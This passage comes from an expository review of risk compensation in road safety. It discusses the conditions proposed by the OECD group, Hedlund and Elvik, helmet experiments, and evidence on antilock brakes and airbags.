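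In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren and colleagues instead defined risk compensation as a behaviour that lowers the objective risk of some event and induces another behaviour that raises it. Researchers can apply this definition without knowing what the designers intended, but they need to know how each behaviour actually affects the risk. The definition also leaves out people who respond to a measure by taking more care, whom the OECD group wanted to include.

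### When the group expected people to adapt

The group also tried to say in advance which measures drivers would respond to. Pfafferott lists five criteria, drawn mainly from experience with vehicles.

The basic condition is that drivers interact with the measure. They must perceive what it does, or at least know about it, and be able to influence the outcome. They are especially likely to adapt if they get immediate feedback, as when a driver feels the car stop sooner. More freedom of action makes adaptation even more likely. For example, a car that stays stable at 180 km/h lets its owner try speeds that used to be too frightening.

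A greater feeling of safety is another warning sign, because drivers come to believe they can cope with critical situations. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg that compares this feeling with how safe the road really is. Safety improves if the road gets better and drivers do not feel correspondingly safer, but it gets worse if their feeling of safety rises more than the road improves. Clearing the view at a junction could therefore lead to more accidents if drivers became so confident that they crossed it much faster.

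Finally, the group looked for extra motives, meaning reasons for driving a certain way other than reaching the destination. A driver who enjoys cornering hard will use better grip to corner faster, while a driver on the school run will not. Pfafferott hoped that car designers and marketing departments would use these criteria to avoid developing features whose benefit drivers would quickly offset by changing how they drive.

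### How to study adaptation and what it costs

If researchers had followed the group's advice, they would have avoided many of the disputes over seat belts. The group wanted them to start before a measure takes effect, state the measure's aims, and write down what adaptation they expect and why. They should then compare behaviour before and after, with a control group that does not get the measure. The group also wanted them to investigate the psychology of the response, since they cannot tell from speed alone why drivers sped up.

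Deciding what to measure is hard. Roadside observers miss tired and drunk driving, and Vrolix also mentions Orr's suggestions that people might offset a safety gain by letting teenagers drive or by setting out in bad weather.

Pfafferott's institute was planning a study that followed the group's approach in East Germany, where engineers were going to resurface old and slippery roads. The researchers intended to measure speeds before and after the resurfacing, on roads with and without the new surface, and to ask drivers the reasons for their behaviour. They predicted that the new surface would make the roads safer, but by less than its grip alone would suggest. Pfafferott expected this method to give a precise estimate of the benefit, because it would include the drivers' response.

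Such an estimate matters for cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on everything that affects people's welfare, intended or not. Suppose a new road surface costs €4 million and would prevent crashes worth €6 million if everyone kept to their old speed. Drivers go faster, which loses €2 million of the safety benefit but saves time worth €1 million. An analyst who ignores this response will report a net gain of €2 million, while one who counts the lost safety but not the saved time will report no gain. The correct figure is €1 million, less the cost of any extra noise and pollution.

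### Hedlund's four conditions

Ten years after the OECD group reported, the road-safety researcher James Hedlund gave a shorter list in *Risky business* (Hedlund, 2000), the published version of his Haddon Memorial Lecture at a world conference on injury prevention in New Delhi. His audience worked on accidental injuries of every kind, and his examples included childproof medicine bottles and hard hats on building sites as well as airbags. He aimed to review the history, theory and evidence of risk compensation, give his own view, and explain what it meant for injury prevention.

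Each of his four conditions comes with a rule about when people will not compensate. Vrolix gives the rules as follows.

- Visibility: if people do not easily notice a measure, they are not likely to compensate for it. The most visible measures are those whose results people can feel directly, such as better brakes.
- Perceived benefit, which Hedlund called "effect": if a measure does not affect someone, that person will not compensate for it. The measure might make the task easier, change the person's attitude or make them feel safer.
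- Motivation: if people are not motivated to change their behaviour, they will not compensate. Their preferences, needs and habits all matter here.
- Control: if someone else tightly controls people's behaviour, they will not compensate. Drivers usually have plenty of freedom, because the police do not rigorously enforce most traffic laws.

"Effect" is a little broader than "perceived benefit". One of Vrolix's examples is a helmet that a motorcyclist finds uncomfortable. The discomfort affects him, but it is hard to see why it would make him ride faster, and it might even remind him of the danger. The effects that matter for predicting risk compensation are those that make a task easier or make it feel safer.

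The motivation rule is also hard to apply to changes in attention. Bjoernskau (1994), in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, pointed out that drivers can adapt before a trip, during it, or through unconscious adjustments of speed and attention. A complacent driver pays less attention without having decided to gain anything by it. If saving mental effort counts as a motivation, nearly everyone has it and the rule excludes very little, but if it doesn't count, the rule wrongly predicts that drivers won't become complacent.

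### Are the conditions necessary, or do they add up?

Hedlund's four rules are closer to a list of necessary conditions, with some allowance for exceptions, than to a score to which each condition adds points. Under each rule, the absence of one condition is enough to prevent compensation, or at least make it unlikely. Masliah uses the softer wording for all four, with adaptation "not likely" if any condition fails. Hedlund called his list a "compensation index", which suggests a score, and Vrolix describes the conditions as interacting, but neither Vrolix nor Masliah gives weights or a formula for combining them.

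The difference affects which measures should cause concern. Each condition could be scored from 0 to 1. A lorry driver knows about his new brakes, feels safer with them and would like to go faster, but a limiter caps his speed. For driving faster than the limit, he scores 1 on visibility, perceived benefit and motivation, and 0 on control. Another driver, with a different safety device, scores 0.5 on all four. Averaging the scores gives the lorry driver 0.75 and the other driver 0.5, so the lorry driver looks more likely to compensate. If every condition is necessary, it makes more sense to multiply the scores, which gives the lorry driver 0 and the other driver about 0.06, reversing the order.

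Multiplying the scores is clearly right for the lorry driver, because he cannot drive faster than the limiter allows. But he can still follow the car in front more closely, so his control has to be scored separately for each thing he might do.

If each condition is necessary, a safety designer can prevent a particular response by removing any one of them, but if the conditions add up, removing one only weakens the response. The claim that each is necessary is also easier to refute, because one clear case of people compensating without one of the conditions would count against it. A defender of the additive view could always say that the other conditions made up for the missing one.

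Hedlund's conditions are necessary for compensation, but people may not compensate even when all four are met. A driver may notice her new brakes, feel safer, have a reason to hurry and be free to speed, and still drive as she did before. Bjoernskau likewise considered motives necessary but not sufficient for adaptation, and asked what possibilities drivers have for acting on them. Hedlund's rules are therefore better for identifying measures that people will not offset than for predicting how much they will offset the rest.

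The conditions also have to hold for the same person. Suppose a delivery company buys vans with better brakes and does not tell its drivers. The manager knows about the brakes, thinks the vans are safer and shortens the time allowed for each round, so the drivers speed up. The manager meets all four conditions, because she can see the improvement, profit from it and change the schedule. The drivers do not meet the visibility condition, so anyone who checked only them would wrongly conclude that no compensation could occur.

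### Bjørnskau, Amundsen and Elvik's six factors

The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik wanted a list because, as Masliah reports, he too objected that an adjustable target risk lets the theory explain any finding. Elvik proposed replacing the general theory with more specific hypotheses that researchers could check. As Vrolix reports, he took six factors from work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen. According to these, adaptation is more likely if:

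- road users easily notice the measure;
- they have already adapted to the hazard that the measure reduces;
- the engineering effect is large;
- the measure makes accidents less likely, instead of making injuries less severe;
- an accident would cause little material damage, which depends largely on the size of the vehicle;
- people can gain something by changing their behaviour.

"Engineering effect" has a different meaning here from Evans's. Vrolix explains that it refers to the size of the physical change, such as how much further drivers can see, rather than the expected reduction in harm. The two can differ, since a strong beam hidden in a car door might prevent many deaths without changing anything a driver can see or feel.

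The most important addition is prior adaptation. Drivers already slow down on a narrow road, so they can become less cautious when engineers widen it. Suppose that, at drivers' usual speed, a stretch of road would have 20 crashes a year if it were narrow and 10 if it were wide. Because drivers slow down on the narrow road, it has only 12. If they kept driving slowly after engineers widened it, crashes would halve to 6, but they return to their usual speed and there are 10. The engineering effect in Evans's sense is a 50% reduction and the realised effect is 17%, so f is about −0.67.

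These drivers drive as they do on any other wide road, so calling them reckless would be misleading. They resemble the people in the laboratory who gave up the extra distance they had kept from unmasked strangers. Hedlund's conditions give no reason to expect a bigger response on this road than on one where drivers had never slowed down.

Elvik's list has no counterpart to Hedlund's control. The OECD group's criteria partly cover it:

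| Hedlund's condition | OECD group's criteria | Elvik's factors |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Driver perceives or knows of the measure; immediate feedback | Easily noticed; large physical change |
| Perceived benefit | Greater feeling of safety | Makes accidents less likely |
| Motivation | Extra motives | Something to gain; little material damage |
| Control | Driver can influence the outcome; more freedom of action | None |
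| None | None | Prior adaptation to the hazard |

Some of the OECD findings match Hedlund's conditions only loosely. The OECD group used "freedom of action" to mean the new things a measure lets a driver do, while Hedlund's "control" is about whether anyone stops her from doing them.

### Whether the lists predict anything

The factor with the most support in Vrolix's review is whether a measure prevents accidents or reduces injuries. Lund and O'Neill (1986) argued that drivers usually get direct feedback from equipment that makes crashes less likely, but little or none from equipment that protects them in a crash, and their statistics fitted this. Sagberg and colleagues (1997) concluded that drivers compensate more for anti-lock brakes than for airbags. These findings support one factor, not the whole list, and they could also be evidence for visibility, since drivers feel their brakes every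 day and may never see their airbag.

Bjoernskau reported in 1994 that preliminary results from a pilot study supported an earlier set of hypotheses "to some degree", which is encouraging but limited evidence. Thompson (2002), in *Risk compensation theory should be subject to systematic reviews*, called for reviews that would assess the scientific evidence as a whole.

The lists fit the OECD group's own verdicts fairly well. Drivers can feel studded tyres and anti-lock brakes at work, and the group considered adaptation to both proven. A seat belt does not change how a car drives, and the group considered adaptation to belts unproven. This fit is weak evidence for the lists, because the group drew its criteria from experience with vehicles like these. Checking the lists this way also risks repeating the fault that Elvik found in Wilde's theory, because someone can always decide whether drivers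 were motivated after seeing whether they offset the measure.

A fair test would need people to score each measure before they knew how drivers had responded to it. It would also need cases in which the lists disagree. For example, a driver in a hurry on an open road knows that her new car has an airbag and feels safer because of it. She meets all of Hedlund's conditions, so his rules don't rule out compensation. Elvik's list suggests that she is less likely to compensate than a driver with new brakes, because an airbag doesn't prevent crashes.

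## Visibility of the measure

The driver who feels safer because of her airbag has probably never seen it. It sits folded inside the steering wheel, and she knows about it because the dealer told her. Another driver knows that her brakes are better because the car stops sooner every time she presses the pedal. Both meet the visibility condition, but they have learned about the measure in different ways. People can become aware of a safety measure in at least three ways:

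- they see it, as a pedestrian sees a painted crossing;
- someone tells them about it, perhaps in an advert or a manual;
- they feel it work, again and again, until they know what it does.

Hedlund thought people were especially likely to adapt when they get direct feedback, as they do from brakes. Sources word his rule differently. As Vrolix gives it, the rule covers measures that people do not easily notice. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, quote it as "If I don't know it's there, I won't compensate for a safety measure". Suppose a mechanic fits better brake pads without telling the driver. Within a week she has learned the new stopping distance and follows other cars more closely, still unaware that anything was changed. Taken literally, the wording in Gamble and Walker rules this out. It makes more sense to count the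 condition as met if people either know about the measure or notice what it does.

### Beams inside car doors

Some cars have steel beams inside their doors to protect people in a side impact. Drivers cannot see or feel the beams, and most have never heard of them, so Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, put f very close to zero for the beams. He did not cite any measurement of how people drive with and without them, but his reasoning is hard to fault. Drivers could otherwise respond only by reading that fewer people were dying and taking more risks as a result. Evans thought that news reports and national statistics could have only a microscopic effect on harm, at least in the short term.

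Drivers see seat belts on every trip, and governments run campaigns about them. Evans thought it essentially impossible that something so prominent would leave behaviour completely unchanged, yet the range he gave for f still included zero. Part of his evidence was a test-track study in which drivers either started or stopped wearing a belt, and neither change had a systematic effect on their speed. A measure that people see and hear about can therefore produce almost as little response as one they don't know about.

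### Tyres, engines and worn brakes

Drivers respond more clearly to measures they can feel. Rumar and colleagues (1976) measured the speeds of Swedish drivers on a bend in an ordinary road, without the drivers noticing. Cars with studded tyres took the bend faster than cars without them, but the researchers estimated that the cars with studs still had more grip left before they would skid.

An invented example shows how both can be true. The sideways grip a car needs on a bend rises with the square of its speed. Suppose that on an icy bend a car needs 0.13 units of grip at 40 km/h, and that ordinary tyres provide 0.20 units and studded tyres 0.30. At 40 km/h, the margin is 0.07 with ordinary tyres and 0.17 with studded ones. If the driver with studs speeds up to 45 km/h, she needs 0.16 units and keeps a margin of 0.14. She has used up about a third of the margin the studs added, but she still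 has twice the margin of ordinary tyres at 40 km/h. She would have to reach about 53 km/h to use up all of the added margin.

The Swedish drivers had presumably chosen their own tyres, so people who like to drive fast in winter may have been more likely to buy studs. The crossing experiment, by Evans and Herman (1976), doesn't have this problem, because the same people drove with both normal and restricted acceleration. Each driver sat in a stationary car where two private roads crossed, while another car approached at a constant speed. The researchers alternated between the two acceleration settings to find the last moment at which the driver would still pull out in front of the approaching car. Normal acceleration gained drivers 0.50 seconds, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of that by pulling out later.

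Before each series of trials, the drivers made several practice starts to get used to the car. This suggests that people can use most of a change after feeling it for a few minutes. It doesn't prove that feeling the change mattered, since Evans and Herman had no group that skipped the practice and was only told about the engine.

Tyres and brakes wear out slowly, which provides a rough test of whether drivers respond to changes they can feel but haven't been told about. Evans and Rothery found that, at two junctions with traffic lights, drivers of newer cars braked harder when they stopped and were more likely to enter the junction after the light had turned red. Kahane found that, among cars involved in crashes, a seven-year-old car was about 30% less likely than a new one to have been hit from behind. Perhaps drivers of older cars feel that their brakes are weaker and start braking earlier,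 which gives the driver behind more warning. But people who own old cars may also drive differently for other reasons.

### Seeing without feeling

People sometimes respond to a measure that they can see but cannot feel working. The pedestrians in Paris stood slightly closer to a masked stranger, even though they had never felt a mask stop a virus. The painted crosswalks were more dangerous than the unpainted ones, and Evans suspected that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security, although approaching drivers were not correspondingly careful.

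If Evans was right about the crosswalks, feedback affects how much people respond to a measure, relative to the right amount, as well as whether they respond. A driver who has practised with a faster car knows roughly how much time it saves her, so she is unlikely to give up far more than that time is worth. A pedestrian has only her belief about how much the paint protects her. She usually crosses safely whether or not the belief is true, so she has little chance to correct it. People who see a measure without feeling it work might ignore it, as belted drivers mostly seem to, or trust it too much.

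The evidence is weakest on the effect of telling people about a measure, because none of these studies varied what people were told while keeping everything else the same. The studies also don't fully isolate the effect of feeling a measure, since the measures that drivers feel also tend to make driving easier, which may be why drivers respond. A better test of the effect of telling people would use a device they cannot feel, such as the door beams, and tell only a random half of the drivers about it.

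### A helmet presented as an eye tracker

Gamble and Walker tested whether people respond to safety equipment when they are not aware that they are wearing any. They recruited 80 people aged 17 to 56 and told them, falsely, that the study was about eye movements. The eye tracker came with two standard mounts, a bicycle helmet and a baseball cap. The researchers randomly assigned 39 people to the helmet and 41 to the cap. They told participants only that the helmet or cap held the eye tracker, and pretended to calibrate the device.

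The participants then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and added to their fictional earnings. Each balloon was set to burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, and players lost the earnings from that balloon if it burst before they banked them. The measure of risk taking was the average number of presses on balloons that didn't burst. Helmet wearers averaged 40.4 and cap wearers 31.1, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the average helmet wearer took more risk than about 72% of the cap wearers.

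Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how much they wanted thrills and new experiences and how easily they got bored. On this 40-point scale, helmet wearers averaged 23.2 and cap wearers 18.8, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. The helmet did not make people measurably less anxious, and neither cycling experience nor how often they wore a helmet explained the results. The helmet could not protect anyone from a bursting balloon, but Gamble and Walker suggested that it had unconsciously brought ideas of safety to mind and so made people bolder in general.

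The best strategy in this game is to stop at 64 presses, and both groups stopped well short of that. Someone who always stopped at 40 would earn about 17% more on average than someone who always stopped at 31, so taking more risk here isn't the same as being careless, and the helmet wearers were, if anything, playing better.

There are also reasons to doubt that the helmet caused the difference. Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, pointed out that the experimenters knew what the study was about and spent some time fitting the equipment, so they could have unconsciously conveyed what they expected. In some kinds of experiment, such expectations shift results by as much as a full standard deviation, more than either difference here. Gamble and Walker did not report where they found their participants. If the participants were students who had heard of the laboratory's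 well-publicised helmet research, they may have guessed the study's purpose. Radun and Lajunen also found it odd that the larger difference was on the questionnaire, which is supposed to measure a stable personality trait. They conceded that nobody can tell whether the experimenters influenced the results.

### An attempted replication

Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, repeated the deception with 40 people in Jena but used a different game. In each round, the player chose between two gambles with the same average payout. The riskier gamble paid either 11 cents or nothing in every round, while the safer one varied, paying either 6 or 5 cents at its safest. The helmet group did not take more risks overall, and the two groups had almost identical scores on the thrill-seeking questionnaire (22.5 and 22.1).

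The researchers did find a difference they had not predicted. People without helmets chose the risky gamble less often when the alternative was very safe, while people with helmets chose it about half the time whatever the alternative was. Against the safest alternative, the helmet group took the risky gamble 49% of the time and the other group 26%. The helmet group also showed less of a brain rhythm that the researchers interpret as a sign of cognitive control, but its strength did not predict people's choices. The helmet wearers did not report feeling safer than the others.

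This is weak evidence against the original finding. With 20 people in each group, an effect on risk taking as large as the original one would have reached statistical significance less than half the time. The study also differed from the original in using a different game and a control group that wore no cap. The new pattern itself needs to be replicated, preferably by experimenters who don't know what the helmet is for.

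Even if Gamble and Walker's result is entirely correct, it is only weak evidence against the visibility condition. Their participants knew they had something on their heads, and most adults would recognise it as a bicycle helmet, but they had no reason to think of it as protection during the experiment. The result would show that people can respond to familiar safety equipment without consciously thinking about safety, even in a task where the equipment is useless. This is a bigger problem for Hedlund's second condition, since the helmet didn't make the game easier or, in the Jena version, make people feel safer. To challenge the visibility condition, researchers would need to give people identical-looking caps, some with a protective shell hidden in the lining, and find that those with the shell took more risks.

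### Reviews of bicycle helmets

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, systematically reviewed the evidence on whether helmets make cyclists reckless, as opponents of helmet laws have often argued. Of the 23 relevant studies they found, 18 did not support the claim, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory, and one was the eye-tracker experiment.

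Ian Walker rode a bicycle with and without a helmet and measured how much room drivers gave him when they overtook. He reported that they passed closer when he wore the helmet. If the helmet caused this, the drivers were responding to a safety measure they could see but that didn't protect them. Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed his data and found no link between the helmet and drivers passing within a metre. The differences appeared only among drivers who were already more than two metres away.

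The count of eighteen against two is not decisive, because most of the eighteen studies could not have detected risk compensation. They compared people who wear helmets with people who don't, and cautious people are more likely to wear them. In one survey, schoolchildren who did not wear helmets scored 31.5% higher on a scale covering alcohol, tobacco, truancy and bullying. That difference helps describe which children wear helmets, but it doesn't measure how wearing one changes a child's behaviour. The same problem can create a false sign of compensation. In Bordeaux, men who chose to wear a helmet rode at 19.2 km/h and men who didn't at 16.8 km/h, though only in areas where cyclists were generally slow. A German study found no link between helmets and speed after adjusting for trip length.

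Only three studies, all Norwegian, measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In the first, 35 people rode down a 400-metre hill in Oslo. Those used to wearing a helmet rode more slowly without one and felt less secure, while the others rode at much the same speed either way. The second, with 27 people, found the same pattern. The third randomised the order of the two conditions and focused on people who did not routinely wear helmets. Even after having time to get used to a helmet, they did not slow down when they took it off.

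The first two studies concluded that their results supported risk compensation, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted them as evidence against it. They argued that slowing down without a helmet does not show that anyone speeds up after putting one on. This is a fair point about helmet laws, which mostly affect people who do not already wear helmets, and those people did not respond. But f compares behaviour with a measure to behaviour without it, and regular wearers did ride faster with their helmets. Their helmets may have made them bolder years ago, or they may have felt uneasy without something they always wear. Everyone in these experiments could see and feel the helmet, but only some of them responded, so visibility was not sufficient to produce a response.

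Any compensation would also have to be very large to cancel the benefit. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) reviewed earlier meta-analyses. The largest found that helmets cut the odds of a serious head injury in a crash by about 60%. A cyclist would have to crash roughly two and a half times as often, in equally severe crashes, to lose that benefit. Riding 14% faster, as the helmeted men in Bordeaux did, seems unlikely to raise the risk that much.

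Büth and colleagues relied on the 2019 review on risk compensation, so they add no independent evidence on it. That review still appears to be the most recent systematic one. Results from individual studies continue to vary. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) mentions a newer study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet reported more risky situations than those who said they did not wear one. *Hospitalizations After Bicycle Accidents* (2026), a hospital study of Spanish cyclists, describes the idea that helmets encourage risk as extremely widespread but disputed.

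### Should designers hide safety measures?

If people cannot compensate for a measure they don't know about, designers might do best to hide it so that it keeps its full engineering effect. The door beams suggest this can work in practice.

Designers can hide only some measures. They can keep quiet about new brakes or a more powerful engine, but drivers will learn what the car can do after a few trips. Secrecy can keep drivers from being told about a change, and sometimes from seeing it, but the strongest responses in these studies were to changes that drivers could feel. Measures that are easy to hide, such as a beam or an airbag, may cause little compensation even when drivers know about them.

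Many measures also depend on the user. A helmet protects a cyclist only if she wears it with the strap fastened, and she should replace it after a hard knock. A driver who doesn't know about the beam in her door has no reason to ask whether the garage replaced it after a collision. Hiding a measure therefore suits equipment that works without the user's help, and even then somebody has to know enough to maintain it.

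Concealing a safety measure also harms buyers. Someone choosing between two cars cannot pay extra for protection they don't know about, so the manufacturer has less reason to provide it unless the law requires it. A parent might buy a second device that does the same job, or keep an older car because the new one seems no safer.

The objection from consent depends on who bears the risk. A driver who knows that her car protects her better may decide to drive faster, and the time she saves benefits her. Someone who hides the protection to keep her driving slowly makes that choice for her. But if her extra speed endangers cyclists who never agreed to the risk, the case for hiding the protection is stronger. Even then, a speed limit would protect the cyclists without deceiving anyone.

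Deception could also backfire. De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023), in *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, argue that people compensate less when they feel they have a say in safety measures, and that rules imposed from above can provoke people into disobeying to assert their freedom. As evidence, they cite a study from early in the pandemic, in which people who voluntarily wore masks outdoors also kept further away from others. This is weak support, because people who choose to wear a mask are probably more cautious to begin with. It is still plausible that drivers who discovered a secret safety programme would trust the next one less.

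Most of these drawbacks come from secrecy, and a measure can be unobtrusive without being secret. Anyone can look up door beams, and mechanics and regulators already know about them. Manufacturers could publish what a device does, explain its limits to people who need to use or repair it, and leave it out of adverts that show the car cornering at speed. Few drivers would read the details, so most would have little to respond to. Those who wanted to make an informed choice still could.

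## Perceived benefit of the measure

Hedlund's second condition holds when the measure changes how the task goes or how safe the person feels. A buyer who looks up the beam in her car door meets his first condition because she knows about the beam, but she does not meet the second if she sees no connection between it and how she drives.

A measure can change the task without making anyone feel safer. In Israel, some traffic lights blinked green for two or three seconds before turning yellow, to warn drivers that they would soon have to stop. Evans reports in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* that Hakkert and Mahalel (1978) concluded that the blinking led to more crashes. Evans suspected that drivers used the warning to get across before the light turned red. If so, they gained useful information rather than a feeling of protection. A later team suggested that the drivers' behaviour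 was less deliberate, and that the blinking pressured them to decide and gave them more chances to decide wrongly.

Perceived benefit differs from visibility because people can notice a measure that makes no difference to them. A driver who never sees snow may know about her car's winter setting but has no reason to drive differently because of it. Perceived benefit also differs from motivation because feeling safer isn't by itself a reason to go faster. A retired man driving to the library may feel much safer with his new brakes, but he is in no hurry. Vrolix notes that a given measure makes only some people feel safer, so whether the condition holds can vary between drivers.

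The main challenge to this condition is Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment, in which participants wearing a helmet took more risks in a game that the helmet could not make safer. That result isn't enough to reject the condition, because the experimenters may have influenced the participants.

### Objective and subjective safety

Klebelsberg distinguished objective safety, which is how safe people actually are, from subjective safety, which is how safe they feel. He expected trouble when subjective safety grows faster than objective safety.

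Suppose a driver keeps 50 metres of clear road ahead and needs 40 metres to stop, which leaves 10 to spare. New brakes cut her stopping distance to 36 metres, so she would have 14 to spare if she changed nothing. Instead she moves closer to the car in front. How much closer depends on how many metres she thinks the brakes save and how much of that saving she chooses to use.

| What she thinks the brakes save | Metres to spare if she uses half | Metres to spare if she uses all |
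|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 13 | 12 |
| 4 metres (correct) | 12 | 10 |
| 12 metres | 8 | 2 |

If safety is measured in metres to spare, the feedback parameter in this example is

f = −(share she uses) × (gain she perceives ÷ real gain)

For the driver who thinks she has gained 12 metres and uses half of them, f is −0.5 × 12/4, or −1.5, so she is worse off than with the old brakes.

Klebelsberg's rule corresponds to the right-hand column. Someone who uses everything she thinks she has gained ends up less safe if she overestimates the gain at all. People who use less have some room for error. In the crossing experiment by Evans and Herman, drivers used about three quarters of the time a livelier engine gave them. At that rate, a driver would have to overestimate her gain by more than about a third to end up less safe.

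The formula also helps distinguish Hedlund's conditions. Perceived benefit affects how large the driver thinks the gain is, while motivation and control affect how much of that gain she uses.

Researchers can rarely measure actual and perceived safety on the same scale. They might know that a junction has 20% fewer crashes and that drivers rate it two points safer on a questionnaire, but they cannot tell from these figures which kind of safety has increased more. This makes it easy to explain a disappointing result afterwards by saying that people must have felt too safe.

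People can also feel less safe than they are. Evans reports that the risk of serious injury and death falls as roads become more slippery, although the number of crashes may rise. He thought the risk probably fell because drivers take more care when braking is less effective.

### Preventing accidents and reducing injuries

Lund and O'Neill's argument about feedback implies that drivers will respond to better brakes but not to equipment that protects them only during a crash. In an economic model, by contrast, an airbag lowers the marginal value of care, so a driver who calculated correctly would take slightly less care. Lund and O'Neill's argument implies that she won't, because she gets no feedback from daily driving about how much the airbag protects her.

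Even if people respond more to measures that prevent accidents, those measures can still be very effective. Street lighting makes driving at night easier, and drivers easily notice it. Vrolix cites a systematic review by Elvik in which lighting a previously dark road cut fatal accidents at night by 64% on average and accidents with injuries by 28%, though about a fifth of the estimates in the review showed an increase in accidents. We can't calculate f without knowing how much lighting would have reduced accidents if nobody had sped up, but much of the gain evidently remained.

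### Taxi drivers with antilock brakes

Antilock brakes are a good test of the first half of the claim, because they are meant to prevent crashes and drivers can feel them work. In the best experiment on them, the Munich taxi trial, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994, *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*) tested the prediction from Wilde's theory that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run. They chose antilock brakes because these had done well in tests but few cars had them yet.

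According to Vrolix, the researchers assigned taxis with and without the brakes at random, and the taxis were of the same make and otherwise identical. The team collected data on accidents from 1981 to 1983, and on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

Vrolix also reports a slightly higher accident rate with the brakes, but the difference was not statistically significant. This would explain why Evans and Pfafferott summarise the result differently.

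A result like that doesn't prove that the brakes had no benefit. Langwieder had predicted that severe crashes in Germany could fall by 10% to 15% if every car had these brakes. If each group of taxis had 200 crashes (a number chosen only for illustration), chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20% in either direction, so the researchers could have missed a benefit of the predicted size.

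The observations of driving are more informative. Drivers with antilock brakes drove faster, turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. They also braked very hard more often and were involved in more situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Because the researchers had assigned the taxis at random, these differences are hard to attribute to the kind of driver who buys better brakes.

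Aschenbrenner and Biehl analysed a further year of the company's accidents. Taxis with and without antilock brakes had similar accident rates overall, but those with the brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should help most. Accidents were similarly severe in both groups, which weakens Evans's earlier conclusion that the brakes had probably reduced harm by making crashes milder.

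The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including driving inattentively when they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. The accidents on slippery roads fit this overestimation. Evans likewise thought the drivers had reduced their caution on snow and ice by more than the brakes justified. In terms of the worked example, they perceived a larger gain on ice than the brakes gave them.

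A Canadian experiment shows how drivers might come to perceive such a gain. Grant and Smiley (1993) had 81 people practise either normal or emergency braking, with or without antilock brakes. People who had experienced the extra control then followed a curve faster, accelerated faster and pressed the brake harder than those who had not. An antilock system does nothing during gentle braking, so a driver can own one for years without learning what it does. Practising emergency stops may also have put some volunteers in the mood to drive harder, whatever they thought of the brakes.

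Unlike the Munich team, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) studied airbags as well as antilock brakes. They filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport and gave the drivers questionnaires. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds, and taxis without them by 2.8 seconds. At 80 km/h, that is a gap of about 49 metres instead of 62. The researchers found less compensation for airbags, as Lund and O'Neill would expect. But they apparently did not assign the taxis at random, so drivers who like to follow closely may have preferred cars with antilock brakes.

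### Antilock brakes in ordinary traffic

Taxi drivers spend all day on the road and may adapt more than most people. Once antilock brakes were common, researchers could also study crashes among ordinary drivers. Vrolix summarises several of these studies, most of which found fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others.

Leonard Evans and Gerrish (1996) studied collisions between two vehicles in five American states. On wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. The increase is probably not risk compensation, although Vrolix counts it as an offset. A car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less time to stop, even if the person in front drives exactly as before. The extra collisions reduce the engineering effect, and they should become rarer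 as more following cars have antilock brakes.

The results on dry roads are better evidence that behaviour changed. There, cars with antilock brakes were 23% more likely to run into a moving vehicle ahead, plus or minus 15 percentage points. Evans and Gerrish suggested that the drivers of these cars were going faster or following more closely.

Other researchers found that cars with antilock brakes had more single-vehicle crashes. Kahane (1994) estimated that fatal single-vehicle crashes rose by 29% on dry roads, and that the overall increase in these crashes completely offset the benefit in fatal crashes between vehicles. Hertz and colleagues (1995) found 24% more rollovers and 36% more side impacts with fixed objects, but when Hertz repeated the study in 2000, only the increase in rollovers was still statistically significant. In Australia, Delaney and Newstead (2004) found that cars with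 antilock brakes had fewer collisions with other vehicles but were 24% more likely to leave the road on a straight stretch and 35% more likely on a bend. They estimated no net change in the risk of a crash.

Careless driving could explain the extra single-vehicle crashes, but so could drivers' ability to steer while braking hard. When the wheels lock, a car slides more or less straight on, however far the driver turns the steering wheel. Antilock brakes keep the steering working, so even a perfectly careful driver who panics and swerves may leave the road.

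The deaths also differ from the pattern Peltzman described, in which better-protected drivers endanger pedestrians. Farmer and colleagues (1997) compared General Motors models before and after antilock brakes became standard. Cars with antilock brakes were in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but in 24% more crashes that killed their own occupants. Farmer's team thought the drivers might be exposing themselves to riskier situations, and that the brakes helped them steer around other people.

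These studies make the early forecasts for antilock brakes hard to defend, but they are less useful for estimating f. Some of the expected benefit was lost because drivers took more risk, as the taxi studies suggest, but some was probably lost because of shorter stops and sudden swerves, which the engineers had not allowed for.

### Evidence against the distinction

*Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?* (Peterson, Hoffer and Millner, 1995) argues that people drive differently when their car has an airbag, even though airbags don't prevent accidents. Two of the three researchers had already studied 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag as standard. Injury claims for these models should have fallen relative to other cars if nobody had changed their driving, but they rose for 16 of the 21, and claims for collision damage rose for 18.

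The 1995 study covered more models and years. Injury claims rose with airbags in two of the year-to-year comparisons, and airbags showed no effect in the other two. The researchers therefore looked at fatal accidents in Virginia in 1993 and found that airbags had not reduced the risk to drivers in single-car crashes, and that drivers with airbags initiated an unusually large share of crashes. They concluded that these drivers drove more aggressively, which cancelled the benefit to themselves and put others in more danger.

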